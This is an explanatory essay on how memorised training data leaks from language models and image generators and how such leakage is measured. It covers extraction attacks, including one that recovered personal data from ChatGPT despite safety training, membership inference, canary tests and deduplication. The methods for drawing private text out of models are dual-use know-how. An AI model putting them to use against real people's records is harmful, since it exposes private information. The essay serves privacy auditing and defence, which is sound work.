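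The fine-tuning study supports this objection. Books with more ratings on the website Goodreads tended to have higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.704, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The researchers also searched two public collections of web text for the longest copied passages. An exact search missed about 90% of the passages over 150 words, but a search that ignored capitals and punctuation missed only about 13%. Most of the longest passages were therefore on the open web as well as in copies of the books.

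*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. The researchers fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports, then tried to extract the names of patients and other people. How often a name occurred in the reports explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. They suspect that the surrounding text, and how useful the name was for the task, mattered more.

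This finding doesn't transfer easily to pretraining. Fine-tuning made up to 25 passes through the data, so even a name that appeared in only one report came up repeatedly. The count also included any output that matched a name anywhere in the reports, so common names were more likely to be counted.

The 2023 attack on ChatGPT is a better answer to the objection. It recovered phone numbers and email addresses despite the model's safety training, though it is unknown how many of these had appeared only once in the training data. The book experiments show that safety training can leave memorised text in place, but they do not estimate how often this happens to a record like Mrs Tarrant's.

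### Who can fine-tune a model

A developer might also object that fine-tuning is not ordinary use. Someone typing into a chatbot can't retrain it, so the relevant result for that person is how GPT-4o behaved before fine-tuning, when it never copied more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 books.

Paying customers can fine-tune some commercial models, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and this can bring back memorised text even when they aren't looking for it. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own collection of fiction to make a writing assistant could accidentally bring back passages from other books, which its customers would then see in reply to ordinary requests.

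Fine-tuning on sensitive data does not always make leaks worse. In models with 8 to 12 billion weights, training on the hospital reports did not consistently increase the number of names that Szep and colleagues could extract. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a customer's fine-tuning from the model's size or from a test of the original version, and would have to test the customised model.

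## What a finite number of test prompts can rule out

A test that finds no memorised text puts a statistical upper limit on how much could remain in the version of the model tested. The limit depends on the number of trials, and it is too low if the test sometimes misses memorised text.

### A million clean trials

Suppose a tester picks N passages at random from the training data, runs the prefix test on each, and gets no matches. Let r be the share of all passages in the training data that the model would complete. The chance of no matches in N trials is (1 − r)ᴺ. A large r would make a clean result very lucky, so the tester rules out any r that would give one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left solves (1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives

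r ≈ 3 / N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3%. A million show that it is below about three in a million.

In *VaultGemma* (2025), Google reported no matches in roughly a million such trials on a model trained on 13 trillion tokens. Each trial used 100 tokens, and the corpus divides into 130 billion passages of that length. Going by the test alone, the model could have memorised anywhere from none of these passages to three millionths of them, which is 390,000 passages, or enough text to fill nearly 300 novels of 100,000 words each. To lower that limit to 1,000 passages, a tester would need 390 million trials with no matches. Google did have a separate reason to expect no matches, because it had trained the model with differential privacy.

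This calculation assumes that the corpus consists of 130 billion separate passages and that the tester was equally likely to draw any of them. Real training sets contain repeats, and a passage can begin at any token. Google also describes its sample as "distributed uniformly across different corpora". If that means equal numbers from each source, a passage in a large source was less likely to be selected than one in a small source. A source that supplied half of the tokens but accounted for only a tenth of the trials could hold nearly two million memorised passages without producing a match.

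The limit also applies to the training data as a whole, so somebody worried about a particular record learns little from it. A random sample of a million passages would have about a one in 130,000 chance of including the minutes of the Harrow Lane tenants' meeting.

### Passages that appear once in a thousand attempts

The most doubtful assumption is that every trial on a memorised passage gives a match. Testers usually make one attempt per passage, with greedy decoding. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* gives an example in which Pythia 12B, an open research model, ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 steps. At the next step the correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Greedy decoding would have completed the passage if it had chosen the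 correct token at that step. Ordinary sampling produced the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

Other passages take much longer to appear. If a model produces a passage with probability q in each attempt, the number of attempts needed for a probability p of seeing it at least once is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For q = 0.001 and p = 0.9, this gives about 2,300 attempts. A single greedy completion misses such a passage if any of its tokens is not the model's first choice. Repeating the million-passage test with 2,300 samples per passage would require 2.3 billion outputs.

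A tester who has the passage and the model's output probabilities can avoid all that sampling. The tester runs the passage through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of the correct tokens to get q. This method, called probabilistic extraction, takes about as much computation as one greedy completion. Hayes and colleagues applied it to 10,000 examples from the Enron emails. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. Sampling, however many times, would have extracted at most 9.04% from the smaller model and 16.07% from the larger.

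With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check for this, the researchers ran the same calculation on spam emails that were not in the training data. They found that 4.4% of the Enron examples each had at least a 90% chance of being produced by Pythia 2.8B within 500,000 attempts, compared with only 0.3% of the spam emails.

The change of method also reversed the ranking of two models of similar size trained on the same collection. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but accounting for repeated sampling gave GPT-Neo the higher rate at every number of attempts. A company using the usual greedy test to choose the safer model would have wrongly chosen GPT-Neo.

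Greedy results can also overstate how much a product leaks. Someone sampling from Pythia 2.8B would need more than 169 attempts per prompt to be nearly certain of extracting as large a share of the emails as greedy decoding did. With fewer than ten attempts per prompt, there are almost no emails they could be nearly certain of extracting. A service that limits repeated queries may therefore expose less text than its greedy extraction rate suggests.

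Some memorised text is so improbable that nobody would ever see it by sampling. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for *The Da Vinci Code* with those for a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer book, excluding that book's quotations from older sources. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per prompt would reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

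Failure to extract text by sampling is poor evidence that the weights don't encode it, but much better evidence that users won't see it when they enter the same prompts.

### Low averages and whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used probabilistic extraction to measure how memorisation varies between books. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. For each book, they took a 100-token passage from the start, calculated the probability that a model would generate the second half given the first, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability of its second half was at least 0.1%.

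A 50-token suffix reaches that threshold only if the model gives the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%. Even predictable prose rarely does. In tests of Llama models on books published after their training, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached it.

In a random sample of passages from Books3, about 0.6% were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. The same model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing made up 90.9% of the first *Harry Potter* book, but only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with less than 2% of their text extractable at the lower threshold of 0.1%.

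The 0.6% average is accurate for a passage drawn at random, but it is badly wrong for *1984*. The researchers chose half the books themselves, including many popular ones, so the study doesn't show how common such exceptions are. It does show that a low average doesn't guarantee a low rate for every document, so a developer concerned about a particular record has to test that record.

### Prompts that find different passages

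A probability calculation still depends on the prompt. Nasr and colleagues report full results of their comparison for GPT-J, which their paper lists as GPT-Neo 6B. They took training passages that earlier researchers had tested with true prefixes and checked which ones the model had generated in several hundred billion tokens of open-ended output prompted with unrelated snippets.

| | Found with true prefixes | Not found with true prefixes |
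|---|---|---|
| Found by open-ended querying | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not found by open-ended querying | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The prefix test, which uses true prefixes, found about twice as many passages as the open-ended method. The open-ended method recovered just over a third of those passages. For a developer who has the training data, the prefix test is the better place to start. But it missed 618 passages that the open-ended method found, about a quarter of that method's total.

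Longer prefixes reduce the number of misses, but they don't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* with prefixes of 25 to 800 tokens. The gains shrank as the prefixes grew, and some long stretches of the book never reached the threshold.

The format of the prompt can matter even more than its length. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that putting the prefix in a chat format, which made the model start a new turn, substantially lowered measured memorisation for every model and prefix length tested. The effect was so large that the researchers left chat formatting out of their main experiments. A developer who runs the prefix test in a chat format may get a low score mainly because of the formatting.

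### Estimating what has not yet come out

Once a test has found some memorised text, a tester can try to estimate how much remains by adapting a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Ecologists catch and mark N fish, return them, and later catch K more. If L of the second catch are marked, they estimate the total as NK/L. Treating the two methods in the GPT-J table as two catches gives 5,010 × 2,417 / 1,799, or about 6,730 memorised passages, which is about 1,100 more than the two methods found between them.

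The formula assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Memorised passages differ greatly in how easily they come out, and the easy ones tend to turn up in both catches, which makes the estimate too low. Nasr and colleagues therefore used the Good-Turing method, which works from how often each passage has appeared so far. In its simplest form, the estimate is

chance that the next find is new ≈ passages seen exactly once / total finds

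Suppose a model has produced memorised passages 1,000 times, and 400 of those were passages it produced only once. The chance that the next memorised passage is new is about 40%. To predict later finds, the researchers simulated one find after another and updated the counts each time.

This method's estimates were also far too low when it had little data. After a billion generated tokens, GPT-J had produced 591,475 distinct 50-token sequences from its training data, and the method projected a total of about 3.6 million. The researchers then generated 500 times as much text and found more than 30 million.

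The ranking of models also changed as they generated more text. In the first billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B produced 811,384 distinct memorised sequences, well ahead of the much larger GPT-J. The Good-Turing projection also put Pythia ahead, at about 4.4 million. But Pythia increasingly repeated itself, while GPT-J kept producing new memorised sequences and eventually overtook it. Pythia produced memorised text more often but had fewer distinct memorised sequences to produce. A short test mostly measures how often memorised text appears, so it can wrongly rank two models on how much they have memorised.

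For ChatGPT, the method gave a minimum of 1.5 million sequences. Nasr and colleagues advised against relying on that figure, because they had far less output from ChatGPT than the method had needed for GPT-J. They based their estimate of about a gigabyte of text on GPT-J's longer run instead.

When a test finds no leaks, Good-Turing estimation has nothing to extrapolate from, so the tester has only the 3/N limit.

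### Near copies and unknown sources

Testers also have to decide what counts as a match. If they count only exact copies, they will miss a leaked passage that has one changed comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) compares exact matching with a rule that allows up to five changed, added or missing tokens in a 50-token suffix. The comparison used OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

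| Method | Exact copies only | Near copies included |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy completion | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Almost none of the Wikipedia text written after the model was trained counted as extracted under any of these methods, so a looser rule alone does not explain the higher figures.

The usual test, with greedy decoding and exact matching, found less than a quarter of what the most sensitive method found. If a test of another model missed the same proportion, a clean result from a million trials on 13 trillion tokens would allow for about 1.6 million memorised passages, rather than 390,000. Google's test also accepted near copies, which would bring the figure down to about 620,000. The proportions may be quite different for other models, so these numbers only show how quickly the limit grows when a test misses memorised passages.

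Many near copies differ only trivially from the original. For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, allowing near copies added 1,606 passages that exact matching had missed. For 1,289 of them, the model could not produce the exact text under the sampling rule used. In one of these, the model's version differed from the book only by a space after a dash, and the model produced that version 78% of the time.

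A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with just two tokens changed, too many to calculate the probability of each. The researchers instead kept the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and added up the probabilities of the final ones that were near copies. The sum is a minimum for the probability that the model generates a near copy, and finding it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

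A rule can also be too loose, as Cooper argues about five-word matches, and then ordinary phrases count as leaks.

An outsider without the training data also has difficulty recognising copied passages. Using a nine-terabyte corpus, Nasr and colleagues identified fewer than half of the copied ChatGPT outputs that they could find by searching the web. With a random 200 gigabytes of that corpus, they would have recognised less than a fifth of what they identified with all of it. The choice of sources also mattered. Adding one collection of more than two terabytes made little difference, because nearly everything they found in it was also in the other collections.

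This makes low counts for closed models hard to interpret. A model may have memorised little, or its training data may not overlap much with the tester's collection. The problem is worst for private records. If the Harrow Lane minutes had never been online but had reached a developer through a purchased email archive, a tester could see them in a model's output and find no match on the web.

### Three measures of the same canaries

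Testers write canaries themselves, so they know the source, but they still have to choose how to measure whether a model has memorized them. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, planted 20 text canaries and 20 image canaries in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles text and images. Each canary contained some standard wording followed by a random code. They then trained the model further on data without the canaries and used three measures to test whether its memorization of them had changed.

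Two of the measures used loss, which goes up as the model gives the correct text a lower probability. One averaged the loss over the first 20 tokens of the canary, and the other over the 13 tokens of the code. The third was the share of canaries that the model reproduced exactly with greedy decoding. The measures disagreed in three cases.

| Further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, code only | Canaries reproduced, before and after |
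|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100%, then 88% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100%, then 100% |
| Finding items on a screen, with half-learned image canaries | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0%, then 0% |

In the first case, the 20-token measure missed a loss of recall because the damage was almost entirely in the last token of the code, which came after the first 20 tokens of the canary. But when Fan and colleagues allowed 16 attempts instead of one, the model still reproduced the canary in 58 of 60 trials. A developer who relied on greedy decoding would have overestimated how much the further training had removed.

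The second case would be more misleading for a privacy test. The 20-token measure suggested that the model's memory of the canaries had weakened, but about 99% of the change was in the standard wording before the code, and the model still reproduced every code. In the third case, the same measure suggested that memory had improved, but the loss on the full code suggested that it had weakened, and the model reproduced nothing.

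These results come from one model, and Fan and colleagues picked the three cases after looking at 34 combinations of training data, canaries and training length, so the cases don't show how often measures disagree. None of the three shows a measure missing a new leak. The narrower practical lesson is that a canary test should measure the whole secret and allow several attempts at producing it.

### Google's published tests

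*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports lower memorisation rates than for Google's earlier Gemini models, and *VaultGemma* reports a similar decline across the Gemma family, Google's models with public weights. Neither the Gemini report nor the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found personal information in the outputs classified as memorised. Google searched for it with an automatic detection service that has broad rules and tends to flag too much, so finding none is more convincing.

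These tests avoid two of the problems described above. Google has its own training data, so it can use true prefixes and doesn't need to search the web for matches. It also counts near copies. For Gemma 3, near copies were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test for exact ones alone would have missed roughly 96% of the copies.

The Gemini report calls near copies a less severe form of memorisation. For personal records, the severity depends on which words change. A copy of the suffix from the Harrow Lane minutes with five wrong tokens could garble "in the evenings" and still give Mrs Tarrant's clinic and telephone number correctly. The errors could also be in the telephone number, which would make it useless.

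The fall in rates between generations is probably more reliable than any single figure, because Google used similar methods each time. But the results for Pythia and GPT-Neo show that a ranking can change with the decoding method or test length. Google could check the trend by calculating probabilities as well as making greedy completions, which would take little extra computation.

Google's finding that any personal information was "below our detection thresholds" does not rule out that the model memorised some. If the sample was as large as VaultGemma's, then by the 3/N rule up to three passages in a million could be both memorised and personal, which again comes to 390,000 in a corpus of 13 trillion tokens.

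A developer could get a much tighter limit from the same number of trials by testing only passages that contain personal details. Suppose one passage in 10,000 does. The corpus would then hold 13 million such passages, and a random sample of a million would include only about 100. If the developer used a detection service to find the personal passages and drew all million trials from those, a clean result would lower the limit from 390,000 to about 39.

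## When reproduced text is not a privacy leak

A privacy test can also raise a false alarm. Suppose a model produces each of these texts, and a search finds all of them in its training data:

- the full text of a common software licence
- the proverb "A stitch in time saves nine"
- the Roman numerals from I to L
- the address of the prime minister's office
- a private person's phone number, which appeared on a single web page

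A tester who counts matches of any length would record five cases of memorisation, but only the phone number looks like a leak.

### Leaving one example out

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the model would still produce the text if the developer had left that example out of training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the question into a score for each training document x:

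mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Comparing a single pair of models would not be very informative, because even models trained on identical data differ somewhat by chance. Roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document.

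In a collection of news articles, a stock-market notice that a website had reissued for many companies scored 0.04, while a report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Among documents with near copies, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). Extraction tests show the opposite pattern, because models reproduce repeated text more readily.

The licence, the proverb and the prime minister's address would all score close to zero because the model could learn them from other pages. The numerals would too, because a model can continue them without having seen that list. The phone number appeared on only one page, and a model trained without that page could only guess it, so its digits would score high if the model had memorised them.

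A text can score high without being private. A recipe for pork and wonton soup scored 0.58, twice as high as the report about the student. Someone still has to read the text and decide whether it could hurt anybody.

A serious leak can also have a low score. If somebody posted a woman's phone number on 50 forums, leaving out one post would change almost nothing, so each post would score near zero even though the model might give her number to anyone who asked. To measure the risk to a person, a tester would have to leave out every document that contains the information.

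Averaging accuracy over a whole passage can also hide a leak. Mrs Tarrant's phone number has seven digits after the area code. If each digit is one token, and a model not trained on the minutes would guess a tenth of the digits correctly, then memorising all seven raises accuracy on the 50-token suffix by only 7 × 0.9 / 50, or about 0.13.

Training 400 copies of a commercial model for this purpose is impractical. Xiong and colleagues describe a version that requires fewer models because researchers leave out whole groups of test examples at once. They count an example as memorised if a model trained on it approximately reproduces it and a model trained without it does not.

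### Passages that come back after removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document. The model with 1.6 billion weights produced the next 25 tokens exactly in about 152,000 cases. The researchers deleted every exact copy of the completed passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. These models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages, depending on model size.

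This happened mostly because the deletion was incomplete. The researchers searched the training data for a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near copies of every one. They then tried a much stricter filter that removed any stretch of text sharing even five consecutive tokens with a passage. About 1% of the passages survived, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The endings were also only 25 tokens long, half the field's usual minimum, which makes it more likely that a model completes one by chance.

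The result is a problem for definitions of training data that rely on matching text. A common rule counts a passage as part of the training data if the two share a run of n tokens. The rule may miss a copy with a few scattered changes if n is 50, but at n = 5 it would count much ordinary English, including text the model had never seen.

Someone could also exploit the rule. The researchers took texts too recent to be in the models' training data and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. None shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce one of the texts word for word after training on versions in which half the tokens were random.

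Cooper and colleagues reply that a near copy is training data for all practical purposes, so extraction is still good evidence of memorisation despite these results. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Liu and colleagues found no case of a model composing a deleted passage without help from similar text or an obvious pattern.

Privacy depends on whether the information was in the training data in any form. Suppose a developer received only a badly scanned copy of the Harrow Lane minutes, full of spelling mistakes. A search for the correct text would find no match, but the model could still have learned Mrs Tarrant's phone number from the scan. The failed search would therefore not prove a false alarm.

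### A fair comparison group

A tester who can't retrain a model can instead run the same test on text the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues show what can go wrong without this comparison. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treats success as evidence of memorisation. With Llama 2 13B, it finds a prompt for the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But it also finds one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, so the method can't show that Llama memorised Gretzky's line, even though it may well have.

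Their proposed test ranks the suspected passage against N comparison passages from outside the training data:

p = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the suspected passage were just another unseen passage, p would be 5% or less at most 5% of the time. The researchers applied the comparison to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 training passages and 5,000 comparison passages from Wikipedia. With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and only one comparison passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

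The calculation is valid only if the comparison passages resemble the suspected ones in everything except whether the model was trained on them. Most problems with membership inference arise because this condition is hard to meet.

### Why membership inference misleads

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tested membership inference on hospital discharge records, where simply being in the dataset is sensitive. But *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that such attacks frequently misclassified records as training data when they only resembled it. An attack might correctly detect that a model had learned from a certain kind of patient but identify the wrong patient.

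Researchers testing large language models usually don't know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so they often treat articles from before its cutoff date as members and newer articles as non-members. The newer articles mention different events and may differ in style. A detector can use these differences to separate the two groups without detecting whether an article was in the training data. Its error rate on new articles is then a poor estimate of how often it would wrongly flag an old article that the developer had left out.

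Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that better attacks won't solve this. An outsider can't know the false-positive rate for a particular text without knowing how the same model would behave if it hadn't been trained on that text, and outsiders can't retrain commercial models.

Comparing the text with unpublished alternatives doesn't help either. If J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and could equally have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained on the web but on none of her books would still give a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because that name appears in reviews and fan pages. An attack that compared the two versions would falsely indicate that the model had trained on the book.

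They accept the extraction of long passages as evidence, as well as random canaries and hidden statistical watermarks that the owner added before publication.

The objection about dates also applies to the OLMo comparison, whose training passages came from entries dated 2021 to 2023 and whose comparison passages came from 2024. The difference in dates is unlikely to explain exact matches of 50 tokens, but it could matter more for ten-token endings, where chance matches are common.

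The argument limits what an outsider can prove to a third party. A developer can search its own training data, so it would use membership inference only to estimate what an outsider could find out.

### Recent attacks on large models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided the comparison problem by training more than 4,000 models themselves. Each model had between 10 million and a billion weights and learned from a random half of a pool of web text, so members and non-members differed only by chance. To attack one model, the researchers compared its loss on a passage with the losses of other models, some trained on that passage and some not.

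They report success as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5. Under realistic training, with one pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model gave 0.553. Training another small model twice on half as much data raised its AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, so repetition makes membership easier to detect.

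The membership attack's success on a passage did not correlate with whether the researchers could extract it. The attack's result, positive or negative, is therefore poor evidence of whether the model will reproduce the passage.

Attacks on commercial models look more successful. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) attacked GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-4.5-Haiku using only the text they returned. At each position in a passage, they sampled the next word ten times to estimate the probability of the true word. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members, the attack caught 42% of members on average, ranging from 22% for Claude to about 67% for GPT-5-Chat.

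These figures come from WikiMIA-25, a successor to a benchmark that sorts Wikipedia text by date. Part of the attack's success may come from differences between old and new articles. The sample was also small, with 120 members and 120 non-members, so about six non-members determined the threshold.

Membership inference is more reliable when a company fine-tunes a public model, because the attacker can compare the model before and after. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on known texts and trained a detector on the changes in their output probabilities. On new models with the usual transformer design, the detector reached an AUC of 0.908. It still caught 17% of members when it wrongly flagged only one non-member in a thousand. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on patient records should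 take this attack seriously, at least if outsiders can see the full output probabilities.

### Exact tests for image generators

Testers of image generators usually call a picture a copy if its similarity to a training image passes a fixed threshold. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) replace the threshold with a comparison. They count how many generated pictures are near-duplicates of training images and subtract the number that are near-duplicates of images held out of training. Then they shuffle the labels "training" and "held out" many times and recalculate. If the model has copied nothing, the true labels should give a result much like the shuffled ones. The test is exact, meaning its false-positive rate can't exceed the chosen level, provided the held-out images were chosen at random.

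They tried it on 24 generators that reproduced essentially nothing and four that copied heavily. An existing test from 2020, which checks whether generated pictures lie closer to the training images than held-out pictures do, wrongly reported copying in ten of the 24. A model that produces only very typical pictures can meet that condition without having seen the training images. Counting near-duplicates and shuffling the labels gave no false alarms and caught all four generators that copied. Shuffling alone was not enough. When the researchers instead counted which set each picture was nearest to, no matter how far away, the shuffled test still flagged seven of the 24, some of which tended to produce pictures closer to their training images without reproducing any.

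Majhi and Bagchi tested individual images by checking whether Stable Diffusion's pictures resembled the source image for a caption more than they resembled random images. This gave 596 false alarms among 2,365 images that the model had not memorised. A caption describes its image, so a picture generated from a caption about a red bicycle can look more like the source image than like a random photograph without being a copy.

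The researchers then measured how closely the pictures generated from each caption matched its source image, and compared the results for suspected captions with those for captions of images the model had not memorised. This confirmed 36 of the 61 images that a benchmark listed as memorised, with an expected share of false discoveries of at most 5%. Most of the 61 raised no privacy concern, since they included product photographs and only a few portraits.

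They also tested defences that change the prompt or how the model uses it. The benchmark flags an image if at least one generated picture passes the similarity threshold.

| Defence | Images confirmed by the new audit | Images flagged by the benchmark's rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 |
| Random words added to the prompt | 11 | 22 |
| Random numbers added to the prompt | 10 | 22 |
| Changing how strongly the model attends to parts of the prompt | 6 | 17 |
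| Adjusting the prompt's embedding, standard setting | 0 | 21 |
| Adjusting the prompt's embedding, stronger setting | 0 | 9 |

All the defences helped, since typical similarity fell for all 36 images. But the audit can report zero while some copying continues, because it uses the median similarity of a caption's pictures and so detects only images that the model copies regularly. At the standard setting, 21 images still had at least one picture above the threshold. Most of the 21 were probably real copies, since only one of the 2,365 control pictures had crossed the threshold before the defences. Someone who can generate many pictures could therefore still get a copy.

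Auditors can also test for the wrong kind of copying. In Stable Diffusion 2, the researchers confirmed no copies of the prompts' own source images, but three quarters of the generated pictures copied some image on the candidate list. The model was reproducing layouts that many training images shared.

### What models reproduce in ordinary use

Most extraction tests use prompts that customers would rarely type, so it is reasonable to test ordinary use as well. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, from June 2026, compares the two directly. It covers three base models with public training data, one of which was checked against both its original English data and the mostly Danish data added later. For each of the four pairs of model and dataset, the researchers generated 10,000 outputs per type of prompt and searched the training data for every output.

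| Prompt | Outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of training documents | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Prompting with natural sentences drew out far less training text than prompting with true prefixes. With no prompt or one common word, the models reproduced about as much as with prefixes, or more, in three of the four pairings. Only OLMo 3 32B without a prompt, which produced the 41.4%, exceeded its prefix result by a statistically clear margin. The lowest figure came from the model with added Danish data, which mostly wrote Danish when unprompted and so rarely matched its English data.

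Most of the long matches from unprompted models were boilerplate. Of 100 matches the researchers inspected for OLMo 3, 72 were coding exercises or other code. Another model produced licences, and the Danish matches were mainly formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Because such text is repeated, leaving out one copy would usually make little difference to the model. But for one model, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurred only once in the training data, compared with 5.1% of outputs from true prefixes. Such a passage could be an obscure piece of code or somebody's medical history.

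In the prefix results, only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs gave the true continuation of the document in the prompt. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a tester who checked only for the true continuation would have missed them.

These rates may not apply to chatbots, because safety training could raise or lower them. The natural sentences weren't a sample of real customers' prompts, and the researchers warn that their scores don't correspond to any legal threshold.

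A tester could measure how often a product leaks by accident by checking its replies to real customers' prompts and counting personal details separately from boilerplate. If one reply in ten million contained a private phone number, a service that sends 50 million replies a day would expose about five numbers daily. A developer could use this rate to compare two versions of a model or decide whether it needs another filter.

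The same rate is little use for estimating the risk to Mrs Tarrant. A neighbour with an innocent question might type her name and address into a chatbot, but such prompts are so rare that they would hardly affect the average. The June study didn't test prompts that name a document's subject without quoting the document. To estimate her risk, a tester would have to try the questions that someone who knew her might ask, and count how often the replies contained her number.

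## Deduplication, output filters and unlearning

Developers can reduce leaks with deduplication, output filters and unlearning. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated passages from the data before training. An output filter blocks copied text before the user sees it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. These measures can prevent many leaks, but none guarantees a limit on what someone could still recover, and each affects how to interpret a later test that finds no leaks.

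### Finding repeated text

Collections of web pages contain a lot of repeated text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word passage about wedding designs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection whose creators had already removed repeated paragraphs.

C4 has about 360 million pages, too many to compare each with every other. To find exact repeats, the researchers used a suffix array. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, so the word "banana" has six. In alphabetical order they are:

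a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other, so a computer can find every repeat in one pass down the list. "Ana" and "anana" are neighbours because "ana" occurs twice in the word. The researchers joined the whole collection end to end, sorted its suffixes the same way, and deleted any run of at least 50 tokens shared by two documents from one of them.

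Exact matching fails on pages that differ in small details, such as flight adverts that are identical except for the airports and dates. For these the researchers used MinHash, which estimates how many five-token runs two documents have in common:

similarity = runs found in both documents / runs found in either

The method compares short numerical summaries of the documents, which is much faster than comparing the documents themselves. With the researchers' settings, the chance that it picks out a pair with similarity s is

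1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

That is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and under 2% for 0.6. A slower check then discards pairs that are not actually similar.

Both methods can miss a copy that a person would easily recognise. Suppose the training data contain a second, badly scanned copy of the Harrow Lane minutes, with five wrong tokens spread evenly among its 100. The two copies have no 50-token run in common. Each error changes five of the 96 five-token runs, so the copies share 71 of 121 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.59. MinHash would flag this pair only about 1% of the time.

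Long documents cause the opposite problem. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a related method that wrongly paired long documents because they used many of the same words. The developers kept those documents and searched them for long shared passages instead. On average, about 22% of the text was still duplicated after exact deduplication.

### How much deduplication helps

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 texts from each without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.93% of the model's tokens belonged to copied passages of at least 50 tokens. The rate was 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the one trained without exact repeats. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text.

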